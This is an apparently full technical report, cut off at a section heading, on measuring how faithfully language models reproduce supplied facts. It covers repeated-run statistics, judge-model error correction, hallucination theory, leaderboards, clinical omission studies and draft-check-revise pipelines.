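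$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude, $A$, is roughly the model's score on a good run. Unreliability, $U$, is the difference in score between a good run and a bad one. If each article in the officer's table is scored by the percentage of the six facts it gets right, two articles score 67, six score 83 and two score 100. Aptitude is then 100 and unreliability 33, so the model can produce a perfect article but the officer can't count on getting one.

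Measuring aptitude and unreliability separately can help explain a fall in the average. Laban and Hayashi compared giving a model its full instructions at once with revealing them over several turns of a conversation. Revealing them gradually lowered aptitude by an average of 16 per cent but more than doubled unreliability, so most of the loss came from bad runs becoming much worse.

With the full instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. The runs agreed more closely at temperature 0 but were not necessarily more faithful, since an article that distorts the same two facts in every run has an unreliability of zero.

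The measure also misses rare errors. With many runs, the 10th percentile does not depend on how bad the worst tenth are. If 95 per cent of articles are perfect and 5 per cent are badly wrong, both percentiles are 100 and unreliability is again zero. The success rates of single facts and whole articles are more useful to the officer.

### How many runs are enough?

The founding year is correct in all ten runs in the table, but this doesn't show that it always will be. If the model gets a fact wrong with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95 per cent upper bound, which is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no errors. For larger $n$ this bound is close to $3/n$, an approximation called the rule of three.

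After ten runs without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of runs gives 30). The bound falls to about 3 per cent after 100 error-free runs and 1 per cent after about 300. Likewise, an officer who wants to claim that fewer than one article in 100 contains an error needs some 300 articles in a row without one.

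According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers have discussed the rule since 1975. They use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody observed in a drug trial. A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. The same is true of a check for omissions.

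Small samples usually miss a rare error. In the earlier invented example, 2.5 per cent of articles left out the headcount. A set of ten runs would contain no such omission 78 per cent of the time, and the officer would need 119 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

Many safety tests run each prompt three times or fewer. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) examined what this can miss by running prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each at each temperature. The responses failed about 5.5 per cent of the time at temperature 0, 6.8 per cent at 0.7 and 7.6 per cent at 1. Failures included harmful answers and answers to requests the model should have refused. In a second stage with four models, Broadwater compared three runs per prompt with 20 to 100, and reports that models with similar scores over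 three runs had clearly different failure rates over the larger samples.

If a prompt fails 5.5 per cent of the time, three runs will show no failure in 84 per cent of cases. If they do show one, the observed rate will be at least 33 per cent, which is far too high. These errors can cancel out in an average over many prompts, so a test with few runs per prompt may still estimate the overall rate fairly well, but it can't identify which prompts fail occasionally. The 5.5 per cent is an average, and could include some prompts that fail nearly every time, which three runs would easily reveal. Broadwater's rates concern safety rather than faithfulness to supplied facts, but the arithmetic of small samples is the same.

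If errors cluster within articles, a table of 100 articles with 40 facts each gives the officer 100 independent observations, not 4,000. Suppose one article in 50 misses ten facts and the rest miss none. The average failure rate per fact is then 0.5 per cent, but a set of 100 articles still has a 13 per cent chance of containing no error. If the 4,000 entries were independent, that chance would be practically zero. Applying the rule of three to all 4,000 entries in an error-free set would therefore lead the officer to conclude, wrongly, that a fact fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

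A common way to allow for clustering is to draw whole articles at random from the set, with replacement, recompute the success rate, and repeat this many times to see how much the rate varies. Fox and colleagues resampled whole medical consultations in this way when they tested how well a model extracts facts from transcripts. The model recovered 646 of 650 facts, with a 95 per cent interval of 98.8 to 99.9 per cent.

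Whole runs may also be correlated. In a companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater cautions that conditions on a provider's servers could affect many responses at once. Intervals that assume independent runs would then be too narrow. Spreading the runs over several days is an easy precaution.

### When the checker is wrong

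Nobody wants to compare 300 articles with a sheet by hand, so a model will usually do the marking, and its mistakes enter the success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the effect. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $q_1$ the probability that the checker accepts something correct, and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects something wrong. The success rate it reports will on average be

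$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

The reported success rate is too high when the true rate is low, because the checker misses many errors. It is too low when nearly all the facts are correct, because false alarms then outnumber missed errors. This is normally the case when a capable model copies facts from a sheet. Suppose the model gets 98 per cent of facts right, and the checker accepts 97 per cent of correct facts and rejects 80 per cent of wrong ones. The reported success rate is then 95.5 per cent, which implies a failure rate of 4.5 per cent, more than twice the true rate of 2 per cent.

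False alarms distort the count of error-free articles even more. If the checker wrongly rejects 3 per cent of correct facts, independently of one another, it will report an error in 70 per cent of articles whose 40 facts are all correct.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

To use the correction, the officer must estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from examples that people have also marked. In one case that Lee, Zeng and colleagues work through, it takes about 200 such examples to get a 95 per cent interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Even that interval is much too wide to distinguish a success rate of 98 per cent from one of 99. In the example above, raising the estimate of $q_1$ from 97 to 98 per cent raises the corrected failure rate from 2 to 3.3 per cent. When errors are rare, it makes more sense for a person to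 reread a random sample of what the checker passes and everything it flags, which removes the false alarms.

The rule of three also gives too low a bound when the checker misses errors. If a checker catches only 36.9 per cent of omissions, as the best prompt that Fox and colleagues tested did, and passes 100 articles in a row, the upper bound on the share of articles with an omission is about 8 per cent instead of 3. The officer's checker should catch more, but someone has to measure its catch rate.

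*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval covers, such as the choice of test items, the examples used for calibration, or repeated runs of the checker. It also warns against assuming that a checker has the same error rates for two different models. If the models are nearly equal, even a modest bias can rank the worse one higher.

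### Failures too rare to find by plain repetition

Plain repetition becomes impractical when failures are extremely rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, consider a model that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. To measure its failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs:

$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{10^{-5}}{(10^{-6})^2} = 10^7$$

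Their workaround relies on rare failures being concentrated in some of the possible inputs. They took school mathematics problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. Three small models answered each version several times, and the most common answer counted. In the clearest case for each model, a single value in the problem accounted for 81 to 86 per cent of the failures. In a problem about counting blue golf balls, when the fraction was set to 2/7, the open model gpt-oss-20b repeatedly calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24.

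The method first samples all versions equally and records which values appear in the failures. It then samples those values more often and repeats the process for ten rounds. To keep the final estimate unbiased, it gives a failure less weight if its version was sampled more often than normal. A failure on a version that was 50 times as likely as usual counts as one fiftieth of a failure. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision. In the other combinations of model and problem, the reduction was at most about 17-fold and often less than threefold.

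This precision let Kim and colleagues distinguish models that ordinary tests would rate as equally good. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025 per cent of the time and the small model Qwen2.5-Math 0.061 per cent.

Taking the most common of several answers removes most random errors, so the errors that remain are mainly systematic. Kim and colleagues caution that the method may work less well on single answers, where failures follow less of a pattern, and they haven't tried it on large models. It is therefore not ready to be used for finding an occasional omission in a single pass. It does suggest that the officer should vary the facts on the sheet as well as repeat the prompt. If a model tends to garble one kind of figure, the error won't show up even in thousands of runs on a sheet without that kind of figure.

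### Few tests of faithfulness use repeated runs

Repeated runs are now common in tests of agents but still rare in tests of faithfulness. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* reports that existing comparisons of models as summarisers score a single summary per document, but its own experiment uses over 28,000 summaries of 96 news, medical and legal documents. Its measure of stability for a document is 1 minus the largest difference between the scores of any two summaries. This measure depends only on the highest and lowest scores, tends to fall as the number of runs grows, and doesn't identify which facts were wrong.

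Kochelka and colleagues and Zahraei and colleagues used single texts generated with greedy decoding, and Roig's repeated runs answered separate questions instead of producing articles. None of these studies gives the success rate of each supplied fact over many articles by a current leading model. A press officer who needs that figure has to measure it, which takes 12,000 checks for 300 articles with 40 facts each.

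## Whether a stronger model can be relied on in one pass

A press officer with no time to generate and check 300 articles may hope to skip the measurement by using the strongest model available. The argument against relying on one pass, even from such a model, has four steps:

1. For every supplied fact, there is some chance that the model omits or distorts it.
2. These chances multiply, so an article with many facts is much less likely to be fully correct than any single fact in it.
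3. Stronger models lower the chance for each fact but do not bring it to zero.
4. One pass is therefore not enough where every fact matters.

All of this sounds plausible, but whether the conclusion follows depends on numbers that the argument leaves out.

### How small a chance can be

The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any fact can be distorted or omitted when the program samples from the full vocabulary. In practice, programs often sample from only the more probable tokens. In the earlier example, a top-p threshold of 0.95 ruled out the wrong founding year but still allowed the model to omit the headcount. The claim that every fact is at risk is therefore false for some distortions but more likely to hold for omissions.

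A chance of error above zero may also be too small to matter, so the argument is incomplete without an actual error rate. If a model mishandled one fact in a million, about one in 25,000 articles with 40 facts each would contain an error, and the pump company would probably never see one.

### Multiplying the chances over 40 facts

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model mishandles fact $i$. If errors are independent, the chance that all 40 facts are correct is

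$$P(\text{all correct}) = \prod_{i=1}^{40} (1 - p_i)$$

With the same error rate for every fact, this gives:

| Error rate per fact | Articles with all 40 facts correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% |
| 0.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% |
| 0.001% | 99.96% |

A rate of 0.5 per cent looks excellent for a single fact, yet it spoils almost one article in five.

The obvious objection is that errors are not independent. An opening that leaves no room for a company profile can cost the article several facts at once. But it is possible to work out how much this could change, because whatever the dependence between errors,

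$$1 - \sum_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{all correct}) \;\le\; 1 - \max_i p_i$$

At an error rate of 0.5 per cent per fact, the lower limit is 80 per cent, if no two errors fall in the same article, and the upper limit is 99.5 per cent, if all the errors fall in the same few articles. The figure of 82 per cent, which assumes that errors are independent, is therefore close to the worst case. The true figure could be noticeably higher if errors cluster, but not noticeably lower.

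The audit tasks from *FinancialAuditBench* allow a rough test of whether multiplying the chances of meeting each criterion predicts how often a model meets them all. Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.84 per cent of the criteria, and each task had about ten. If errors were independent, it would pass 0.9584 to the tenth power, or 65 per cent, of its attempts. It actually passed 69 per cent. The calculation ignores differences between tasks, but on this evidence multiplying the chances is a decent approximation for real output.

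### LeCun's version of the argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a much more sweeping version of this argument in 2023. He supposed that each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. A text of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. LeCun accepted that training can make $e$ smaller, but held that it can't remove the problem, and that a real solution would need models that do not write one token after another. With $e = 0.001$, a 1,200-token article would be correct 30 per cent of the time, and a text of 10,000 tokens almost never.

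The formula assumes that every token carries the same risk, that the risks are independent, and that a text can never recover from an error. The first assumption is clearly wrong for the pump article, because most of its tokens are function words, or choices such as "makes" or "builds" that cannot make a fact wrong. If only 100 of the 1,200 tokens carry the risk, the chance of a correct article rises from 30 to 90 per cent.

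Dropping the third assumption changes the picture even more. Suppose that at each step a correct text goes wrong with probability $e$, and a text that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. In a long text, the chance of being on track then settles at

$$\frac{r}{e + r}$$

instead of falling towards zero. With $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.05$, it settles at 98 per cent, however long the text becomes. This fits what happens when models reason at length. GPT-6 Astra passed three times as many audit attempts at its highest reasoning effort as at its lowest, although a higher effort normally means far more tokens and hence, by LeCun's formula, far more chances to fail.

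Part of LeCun's argument still holds. A model can correct a mistake in its reasoning without leaving a trace in the answer, but it can't do that in a published article. If one paragraph has the company opening in 1986 and a later one has it opening in 1987, the later paragraph doesn't correct the earlier one. Errors therefore do add up in finished text where nothing can be deleted, but over the facts at risk rather than over every token. The officer has 40 such facts, so the exponent stays fixed unless the sheet changes, whereas LeCun's grows without limit.

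### Is there a proof that errors can't reach zero?

Two theoretical papers are sometimes cited as proof that no model, however strong, can avoid hallucinating. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's date of birth, that a model can't infer from any pattern and can only learn by seeing them in training. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data miss altogether, a result that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must give some probability to statements absent from its training data. It has no way to pick out the true ones, so it will mostly produce false ones. Its hallucination rate is therefore at least roughly the share of facts that appeared once. If a fifth of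 the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

None of this applies to a headcount printed in the prompt. The model doesn't need to have seen the pump company's headcount of 412 in training, and the number is no longer arbitrary once the sheet is part of the text the model continues.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, have a more general result, which does allow for prompts. They imagine using the model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, and show that, apart from some correction terms,

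$$\text{error rate when generating} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{error rate when sorting}$$

A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones. If a person is obscure, the model can't tell whether a stated birthday is right. But it can easily check "the company has 412 employees" against a sheet in the prompt, so its error rate in judging such statements is close to zero. The theorem then allows its error rate in generating them to be close to zero as well.

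The result has some bearing on supplied facts. One of the paper's examples is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which some models got wrong even though the prompt contains everything they need. But that is a weakness of particular models, and a better one need not share it. The paper also rejects the idea that hallucination is inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it doesn't know. No theorem therefore rules out a model that copies 40 facts perfectly, but whether one exists has to be tested.

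### The leaderboards

For several years, Vectara has ranked models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material, and in November 2025 it started a harder version of the ranking. Each model summarises 7,731 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, sport and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts the model to use only the article, infer nothing and keep the summary under a fifth of the article's length. Its detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

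At the launch, the lowest rate was 3.3 per cent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, had a rate of 13.6 per cent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which all reason before answering, were above 10 per cent. These models have since had successors, so the ranking is no guide to what to buy now, but it is evidence against the idea that the stronger of two models will also be the more faithful.

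The percentages are shares of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, so a summary with five such claims counts the same as a summary with one. If we assume that an average summary contains ten statements and that errors are independent, a model with errors in 3.3 per cent of summaries would make errors in about 0.33 per cent of statements, and 87 per cent of its 40-fact articles would be free of errors. For a model with errors in 10 per cent of summaries, 66 per cent of such articles would be free of errors.

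I would not put much weight on those figures, for the officer's purpose, even as estimates.

Every mistake the detector makes affects these rates. Vectara also sells the detector and recommends it to customers at the end of the launch post. If the detector wrongly flagged three sound summaries in a hundred, nearly all of the best model's 3.3 per cent could be false alarms. Tamber and colleagues say they developed FaithJudge, a method Vectara also publishes, because of the limitations of existing detectors. The ranking also ignores omissions, so a model that reduced every article to one safe sentence would do very well.

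Google's FACTS Grounding test closes part of that gap. Models write long answers to requests about a supplied document, and an answer fails if even one claim lacks support or if the answer is too vague to meet the request (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). In one of the paper's examples, a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell gets the answer that the company "faced challenges in Q3". This second rule catches gross evasion, but not a single missing fact in an otherwise full answer.

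Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2 per cent. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was much better at recalling facts from training but scored 69.0 here. GPT-5 scored 69.6 and the later GPT-5.1 only 50.0.

The score of 74.2 averages the verdicts of two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and both make mistakes, so it does not imply a failure rate of 26 per cent. On 320 answers that people had also rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17 per cent of the answers that people considered sound, and GPT-5 rejected 27 per cent. If the judges were as strict on the leaderboard as they were here, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78, and the best model was already close to that ceiling. The judges' published accuracy implies that they also passed some faulty answers, about half of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a third for GPT-5.

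A third test seems to contradict the claim that strong models still make errors. In HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, GPT-5 and the older o3 both have a perfect 100 for faithfulness. The same models look very different in the two rankings:

| Model | FACTS Grounding | HKU faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 100 |
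| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 80 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 96 |

All 37 faithfulness scores in the Hong Kong table are multiples of 4, as they would be if each model were tested on 25 pass-or-fail items. If they were produced that way, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11 per cent. The table is therefore weak evidence for an error rate of zero. The model o3 also comes joint first in one column and second to last in the other, which is a good reason not to treat either number as a property of the model alone.

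### Omissions in clinical summaries

Hospitals have counted omissions the most, because a missing allergy can hurt someone, and the counts are high. Lin and colleagues tested OmitEHR on summaries of hospital stays written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that led FACTS Grounding. At least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. This is a minimum, since the clinicians saw only ten candidate omissions per summary from OmitEHR.

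Omissions usually outnumber inventions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries from a tool already in use, and Lin and colleagues report 46 omissions and five hallucinations. One of the hallucinations, which this report would call a distortion, changed a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives their results as 3.45 per cent for omissions and 1.47 per cent for hallucinations. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters described more omissions than inaccuracies, though they often praised the summaries for filtering out what didn't matter. Some of the inaccuracies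 resemble the example of the pump company's permit, such as a statement that a patient had received a drug that a doctor had only considered giving.

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, is an exception to this pattern, as it found 19 hallucinations and only one omission. The ratio between the two kinds of error depends so much on the task, the prompt and what the reviewers were looking for that no general figure is reliable.

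Products on the market are not much better than the research systems. Fox and colleagues report on 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a medical note. Of these notes, 31.3 per cent contained at least one verified failure, or 24.8 per cent after excluding invented identity details and dates that a patient's record would have supplied. Two of the three scribes documented physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

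All of these models had to pick out what was important from long, untidy material, which the officer's model doesn't have to do. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) uses input somewhat closer to a fact sheet, because its models listed patients' medications from structured health records. Even there, every combination of model and data format was better at avoiding wrong entries than at including all the right ones.

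Kochelka and colleagues still provide the closest figures. Their large models turned at most nine facts into text and left one out in 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of texts. At the same rate per fact, at least 1.3 to 2.2 per cent of articles with 40 facts would have an omission. The true figure could be higher, because faithfulness declined as the number of facts grew, or lower, because an automatic judge counted the omissions and some may be false alarms. The models were also open and not the strongest available. Still, about 2 per cent is a more sensible starting guess for the pump article than the 13.6 per cent from Vectara or the five omissions per summary from the hospital.

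### What a stronger model improves

Average error rates don't show whether a stronger model makes fewer random errors, fewer systematic ones or both. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in October 2026 on a different task, finding the component that caused a failure in a large software system. The study ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times on each of 90 cases. Each model worked in two ways, by writing database queries and through the coding program Codex.

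They adapted the measures of aptitude and unreliability to three runs. Aptitude is the share of cases that a model solved at least once, and unreliability is the share it solved in some runs but not all. From Luna to Sol, aptitude rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while unreliability fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The share of cases solved in all three runs therefore rose by at least 26 points. Nearly all the benefit of the stronger model came from reliably solving cases that the weaker one already solved some of the time.

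Luna never solved 14 to 16 per cent of the cases, so Sol must have failed every attempt at between 7 and 14 per cent of them. Sol's consistent failures were about as common as its occasional ones, or more so, whereas Luna's occasional failures were more than twice as common as its consistent ones. If articles followed the same pattern, a better model would mostly remove occasional errors, and the officer could find many of the remaining errors by reading a handful of drafts.

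That condition is doubtful, because diagnosing a failure is very different from copying facts from a sheet, and three runs will miss many occasional failures. Even Claude Opus 5.5, a very strong model, failed far more of the audit tasks occasionally than every time, so random failure was still the larger problem there.

The comparison between Luna and Sol also concerns agents that take many steps. Bi and colleagues tested a one-shot method, which puts an extract of the data into a single prompt, but they repeated it three times only with Luna. It was about as unreliable as the agents, and the share of cases it never solved was 26 per cent, about 10 points higher than theirs. Missing information may explain part of this, because fixed rules chose what went into the prompt. In single runs, the one-shot method solved more cases with stronger models, rising from 60 per cent with Luna to 74 with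 Sol and 82 with GPT-6 Astra.

A single call also did better than several more elaborate systems. Averaged over three mid-priced models, it found the cause in 65 per cent of cases, while five published systems with prescribed stages, specialist roles or votes found it in between 16 and 53 per cent. Extra steps don't help if they keep the model from seeing the relevant facts. In one case, the logs showed a shop's inventory service refusing its cart service, with refusals rising from 43 to 609. The single call was given those lines and got the answer right in all three runs. One of the staged systems followed a procedure that didn't include reading the logs, and it wrongly blamed the cart service.

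### Is hidden reasoning still a single pass?

Many current models can draft an article in their reasoning, check it against the sheet and add the missing headcount before the user sees any text. This is still a single pass by the definition used so far, but it can work like a small pipeline. An argument that assumes a single pass includes no checking is therefore out of date.

Some evidence suggests that one generation can contain a useful check. In tests by Fox and colleagues, a single prompt that listed and checked the facts caught more omissions than the version in separate steps, but it also raised more false alarms. It cost about a tenth as much for a single note.

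Unlike a separate check, however, hidden checking is left to the model, and the officer usually can't see whether it happened. It also comes before the final answer. Even after checking a draft thoroughly, the model writes the final article token by token, and nothing compares that version with the sheet. The model will usually copy its corrected draft well, but it can still introduce an error. Because the checking takes place in the same context as the drafting, the model may also justify its own mistake, as GPT-4 did with the invented flight.

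Results on how much reasoning helps are mixed. Higher effort improved GPT-6 Astra's results enormously on the audit tasks, but in the software diagnoses of Bi and colleagues it added only 2 to 4 points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. For faithfulness, the Hong Kong table compares five models with and without an explicit thinking mode. Thinking made no difference to the scores of two (GPT-5 and Qwen 3) and lowered those of three (Claude 4 Opus, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Grok 3), though with so few test items, the differences of 4 to 8 points may be noise. Vectara's high rates for reasoning models also suggest that reasoning does not improve faithfulness, but those models differ from the others in many other ways.

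None of these tests told the models to go through a list of facts before answering. A model that uses its reasoning to interpret the source may well add inferences that a strict judge rejects, while one that checks off a 40-line list should omit less. This is a guess, but the officer could easily test it by adding the instruction to the prompt and repeating the runs.

### How much error is acceptable

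Whether one pass is enough depends on how many faulty articles the officer can tolerate. Suppose first that one in 20 is acceptable. If errors are independent, the model can then mishandle at most one fact in 780, however many articles the company publishes. The estimated omission rate, about 2 per cent of articles, would meet this standard if distortions and additions are also rare.

Now suppose instead that the company wants a 95 per cent chance that everything it publishes is correct. The permitted error rate then shrinks with every additional article:

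| Articles published | Facts in total | Highest acceptable error rate per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 in 780 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 1 in 78,000 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 1 in 780,000 |

No published test comes close to showing that a model meets the last two of these. For 100 articles, at most about one article in 1,950 may contain an error, and by the rule of three the officer would need about 5,800 correct articles in a row to show that a model meets that limit. A model may already be that accurate, but nobody could responsibly rely on it without the evidence.

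The argument is weaker than it looks for a single article. If the model gets the whole article right 98 times out of 100, many people would accept the risk for a company profile, but few would for a list of drug doses. An officer who checks the article against the sheet is also no longer relying on one pass alone.

The argument also can't show that any other method would do better. A second model call has its own chance of error, and a checker can miss an omission or "correct" a sentence that was right. A pipeline has to meet the same error limits as a single pass, and its later steps help it do that only if they remove more errors than they introduce.

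## Splitting the work into drafting, checking and revising

The most common alternative to a single pass is to write a draft, compare it with the source, and correct any errors found, all in separate steps. Recent studies give reasons to doubt both the comparison and the corrections.

### The usual steps

For the pump company's article, the pipeline would run like this:

1. List the facts. The officer or a model splits the sheet into 40 separate statements, keeping "if the city grants a permit" attached to the second plant. The list helps the checker to find omissions.
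2. Plan. The model assigns every fact to a paragraph. This targets omissions that start with an unlucky opening, since the headcount now has a place however the article begins.
3. Draft. The model writes the article from the sheet and the plan. This step removes no errors, and most of them start here.
4. Check. The checker compares the sheet and the draft in both directions, so that it can find unsupported additions as well as omissions and distortions.
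5. Repair. The model receives the list of failures and changes only the sentences concerned.
6. Check again. The checker goes through the whole article, because a repair to one sentence can push out or alter a neighbouring fact.

Many published systems use some version of this sequence. *RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) describes one for organisations that can't send confidential reports to an outside service and so rely on small open models. One model plans the sections, another writes them one at a time, and a checker splits each section into claims and looks for support in the source. If fewer than 80 per cent of the claims have support, another model revises the unsupported sentences, up to three times. That threshold would let through an article with eight unsupported claims out of 40. The officer's rule requires a threshold of 100 per cent, at which every supported claim that the checker wrongly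 flags would also trigger a revision.

### RARR and Chain-of-Verification

Two systems from the early 2020s established the pattern of drafting, checking and revising. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) was designed to correct text from any model without retraining it. It generates questions about a finished passage, searches the web for evidence on each one, and uses a language model to check whether the passage and the evidence imply the same answer. If they don't, the model edits the passage. In one example from its prompts, a passage states that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The evidence gives two hours, and the edit changes only that figure.

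An editor that cared only about agreement with the evidence could replace the whole passage with the evidence. Gao and colleagues therefore also scored how much of the original text survived:

$$\text{preservation} = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{characters changed}}{\text{length of the original}},\; 0\right)$$

This score is zero if the edit alters the intent of the passage. Changing 1986 to 1987 in a 5,000-character article would score 0.9998. The system also rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half of the text, because the editing model sometimes rewrote far more than the evidence required.

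Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used no outside evidence. Their model writes a draft, plans questions that would test it, answers them, and rewrites the draft using the answers. They compared several ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model answers with its draft still in view, so it may repeat the draft's mistakes. The two-step and factored versions both hide the draft. The two-step version puts all the questions in a single prompt, while the factored version gives each question its own.

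One test asked for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, from Llama 65B, an open model of the time:

| Method | Share of names correct | Correct names per question | Wrong names per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Hiding the draft helped. The two-step version removed about three-quarters of the wrong names, along with about a third of the correct ones. That may be acceptable in a list of politicians, but in the pump article every correct fact that a revision removes is an omission. On a set of short factual questions, the factored version raised the share of correct answers it found from 0.38 to 0.46, so revision does not have to lose correct facts.

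Both systems take their questions from the draft, so neither can find an omission. The officer has to take questions from the sheet as well.

### A news corrector from August 2026

Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, built a descendant of RARR. Qwen-Plus extracts up to ten claims from a news summary. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the source article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, read this evidence and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly it contradicts the claim. If the average rating for any claim exceeds 0.5, Qwen-Plus writes down what is wrong and how to correct it, then rewrites the summary with as few changes as possible. The cycle runs up to three times.

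They tested it on 100 summaries, of which 43 were faithful and 57 contained a planted error such as a changed name, date or quantity. The average factuality score, which a model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 81 to 82. The system left the 43 faithful summaries unchanged. On the 57 with planted errors, the score rose from 67 to 69, so most of the errors evidently survived. When the researchers replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama 3.3 70B, the system made no edits, although more than half of the summaries were wrong.

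The system's large lead over RARR is weak evidence of how well it works, because RARR's score of 60 comes from another paper and uncorrected summaries already scored 81.

The summaries also received higher human ratings for factual reliability after correction, with the average rising from 3.72 to 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. Three people with training in journalism or related fields compared 50 summaries before and after correction, without knowing which was which. Xie and Ni report that the system changed only a small fraction of the summaries and left the others word for word as they were, which is hard to reconcile with an average gain of 0.36. A summary can gain at most four points, so at least 9 per cent of them would have to go from the worst rating to the best, or many more would have to improve by a realistic amount. Some of the gain may therefore be noise in the ratings.

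Their use of the web as evidence would also cause trouble for the press officer. If an old web page gives the company's headcount as 380, a checker that consults the web may replace the sheet's figure of 412 with 380. A check for faithfulness should use only the sheet.

### The arithmetic for 40 facts

Let $e$ be the share of facts that the draft gets wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the checker catches, and $d$ the share of facts that the revision damages. If the model repairs every error the checker catches, and errors are independent, then approximately

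$$P(\text{all 40 correct}) = \big(1 - e(1-c) - d\big)^{40}$$

At $e = 0.5$ per cent, a single pass gets all 40 facts right in 82 per cent of articles. Adding a check and a revision changes this as follows:

| Errors caught | Facts damaged by revision | Facts wrong at the end | Articles with all 40 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.1% | 96% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 92% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 82% |
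| 36.9% | 0 | 0.32% | 88% |

The first row shows the benefit of the pipeline, which reduces the share of faulty articles from 18 per cent to 4 per cent. In the second row, the revision damages one fact in 1,000, which nearly doubles the share from 4 per cent. If the revision damages one fact in 250, the benefit disappears entirely. The last row assumes that every error is an omission and that the officer's checker catches omissions only at the best rate Fox and colleagues measured in medical notes.

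False alarms can do damage by prompting the model to change a sentence that was right. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, used a language model to look for errors in translations of sentences into formal logic, and it flagged only about 3 per cent of the correct ones. Even at that low rate, checking an article with 40 facts, nearly all correct, would produce 1.2 false alarms and 0.16 genuine catches, so nearly nine flags out of ten would be wrong. If about one unnecessary repair in seven damages the fact, the pipeline adds as many errors as it removes, and if more do, it makes the article less accurate.

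### Why more retries can't make up for a lenient checker

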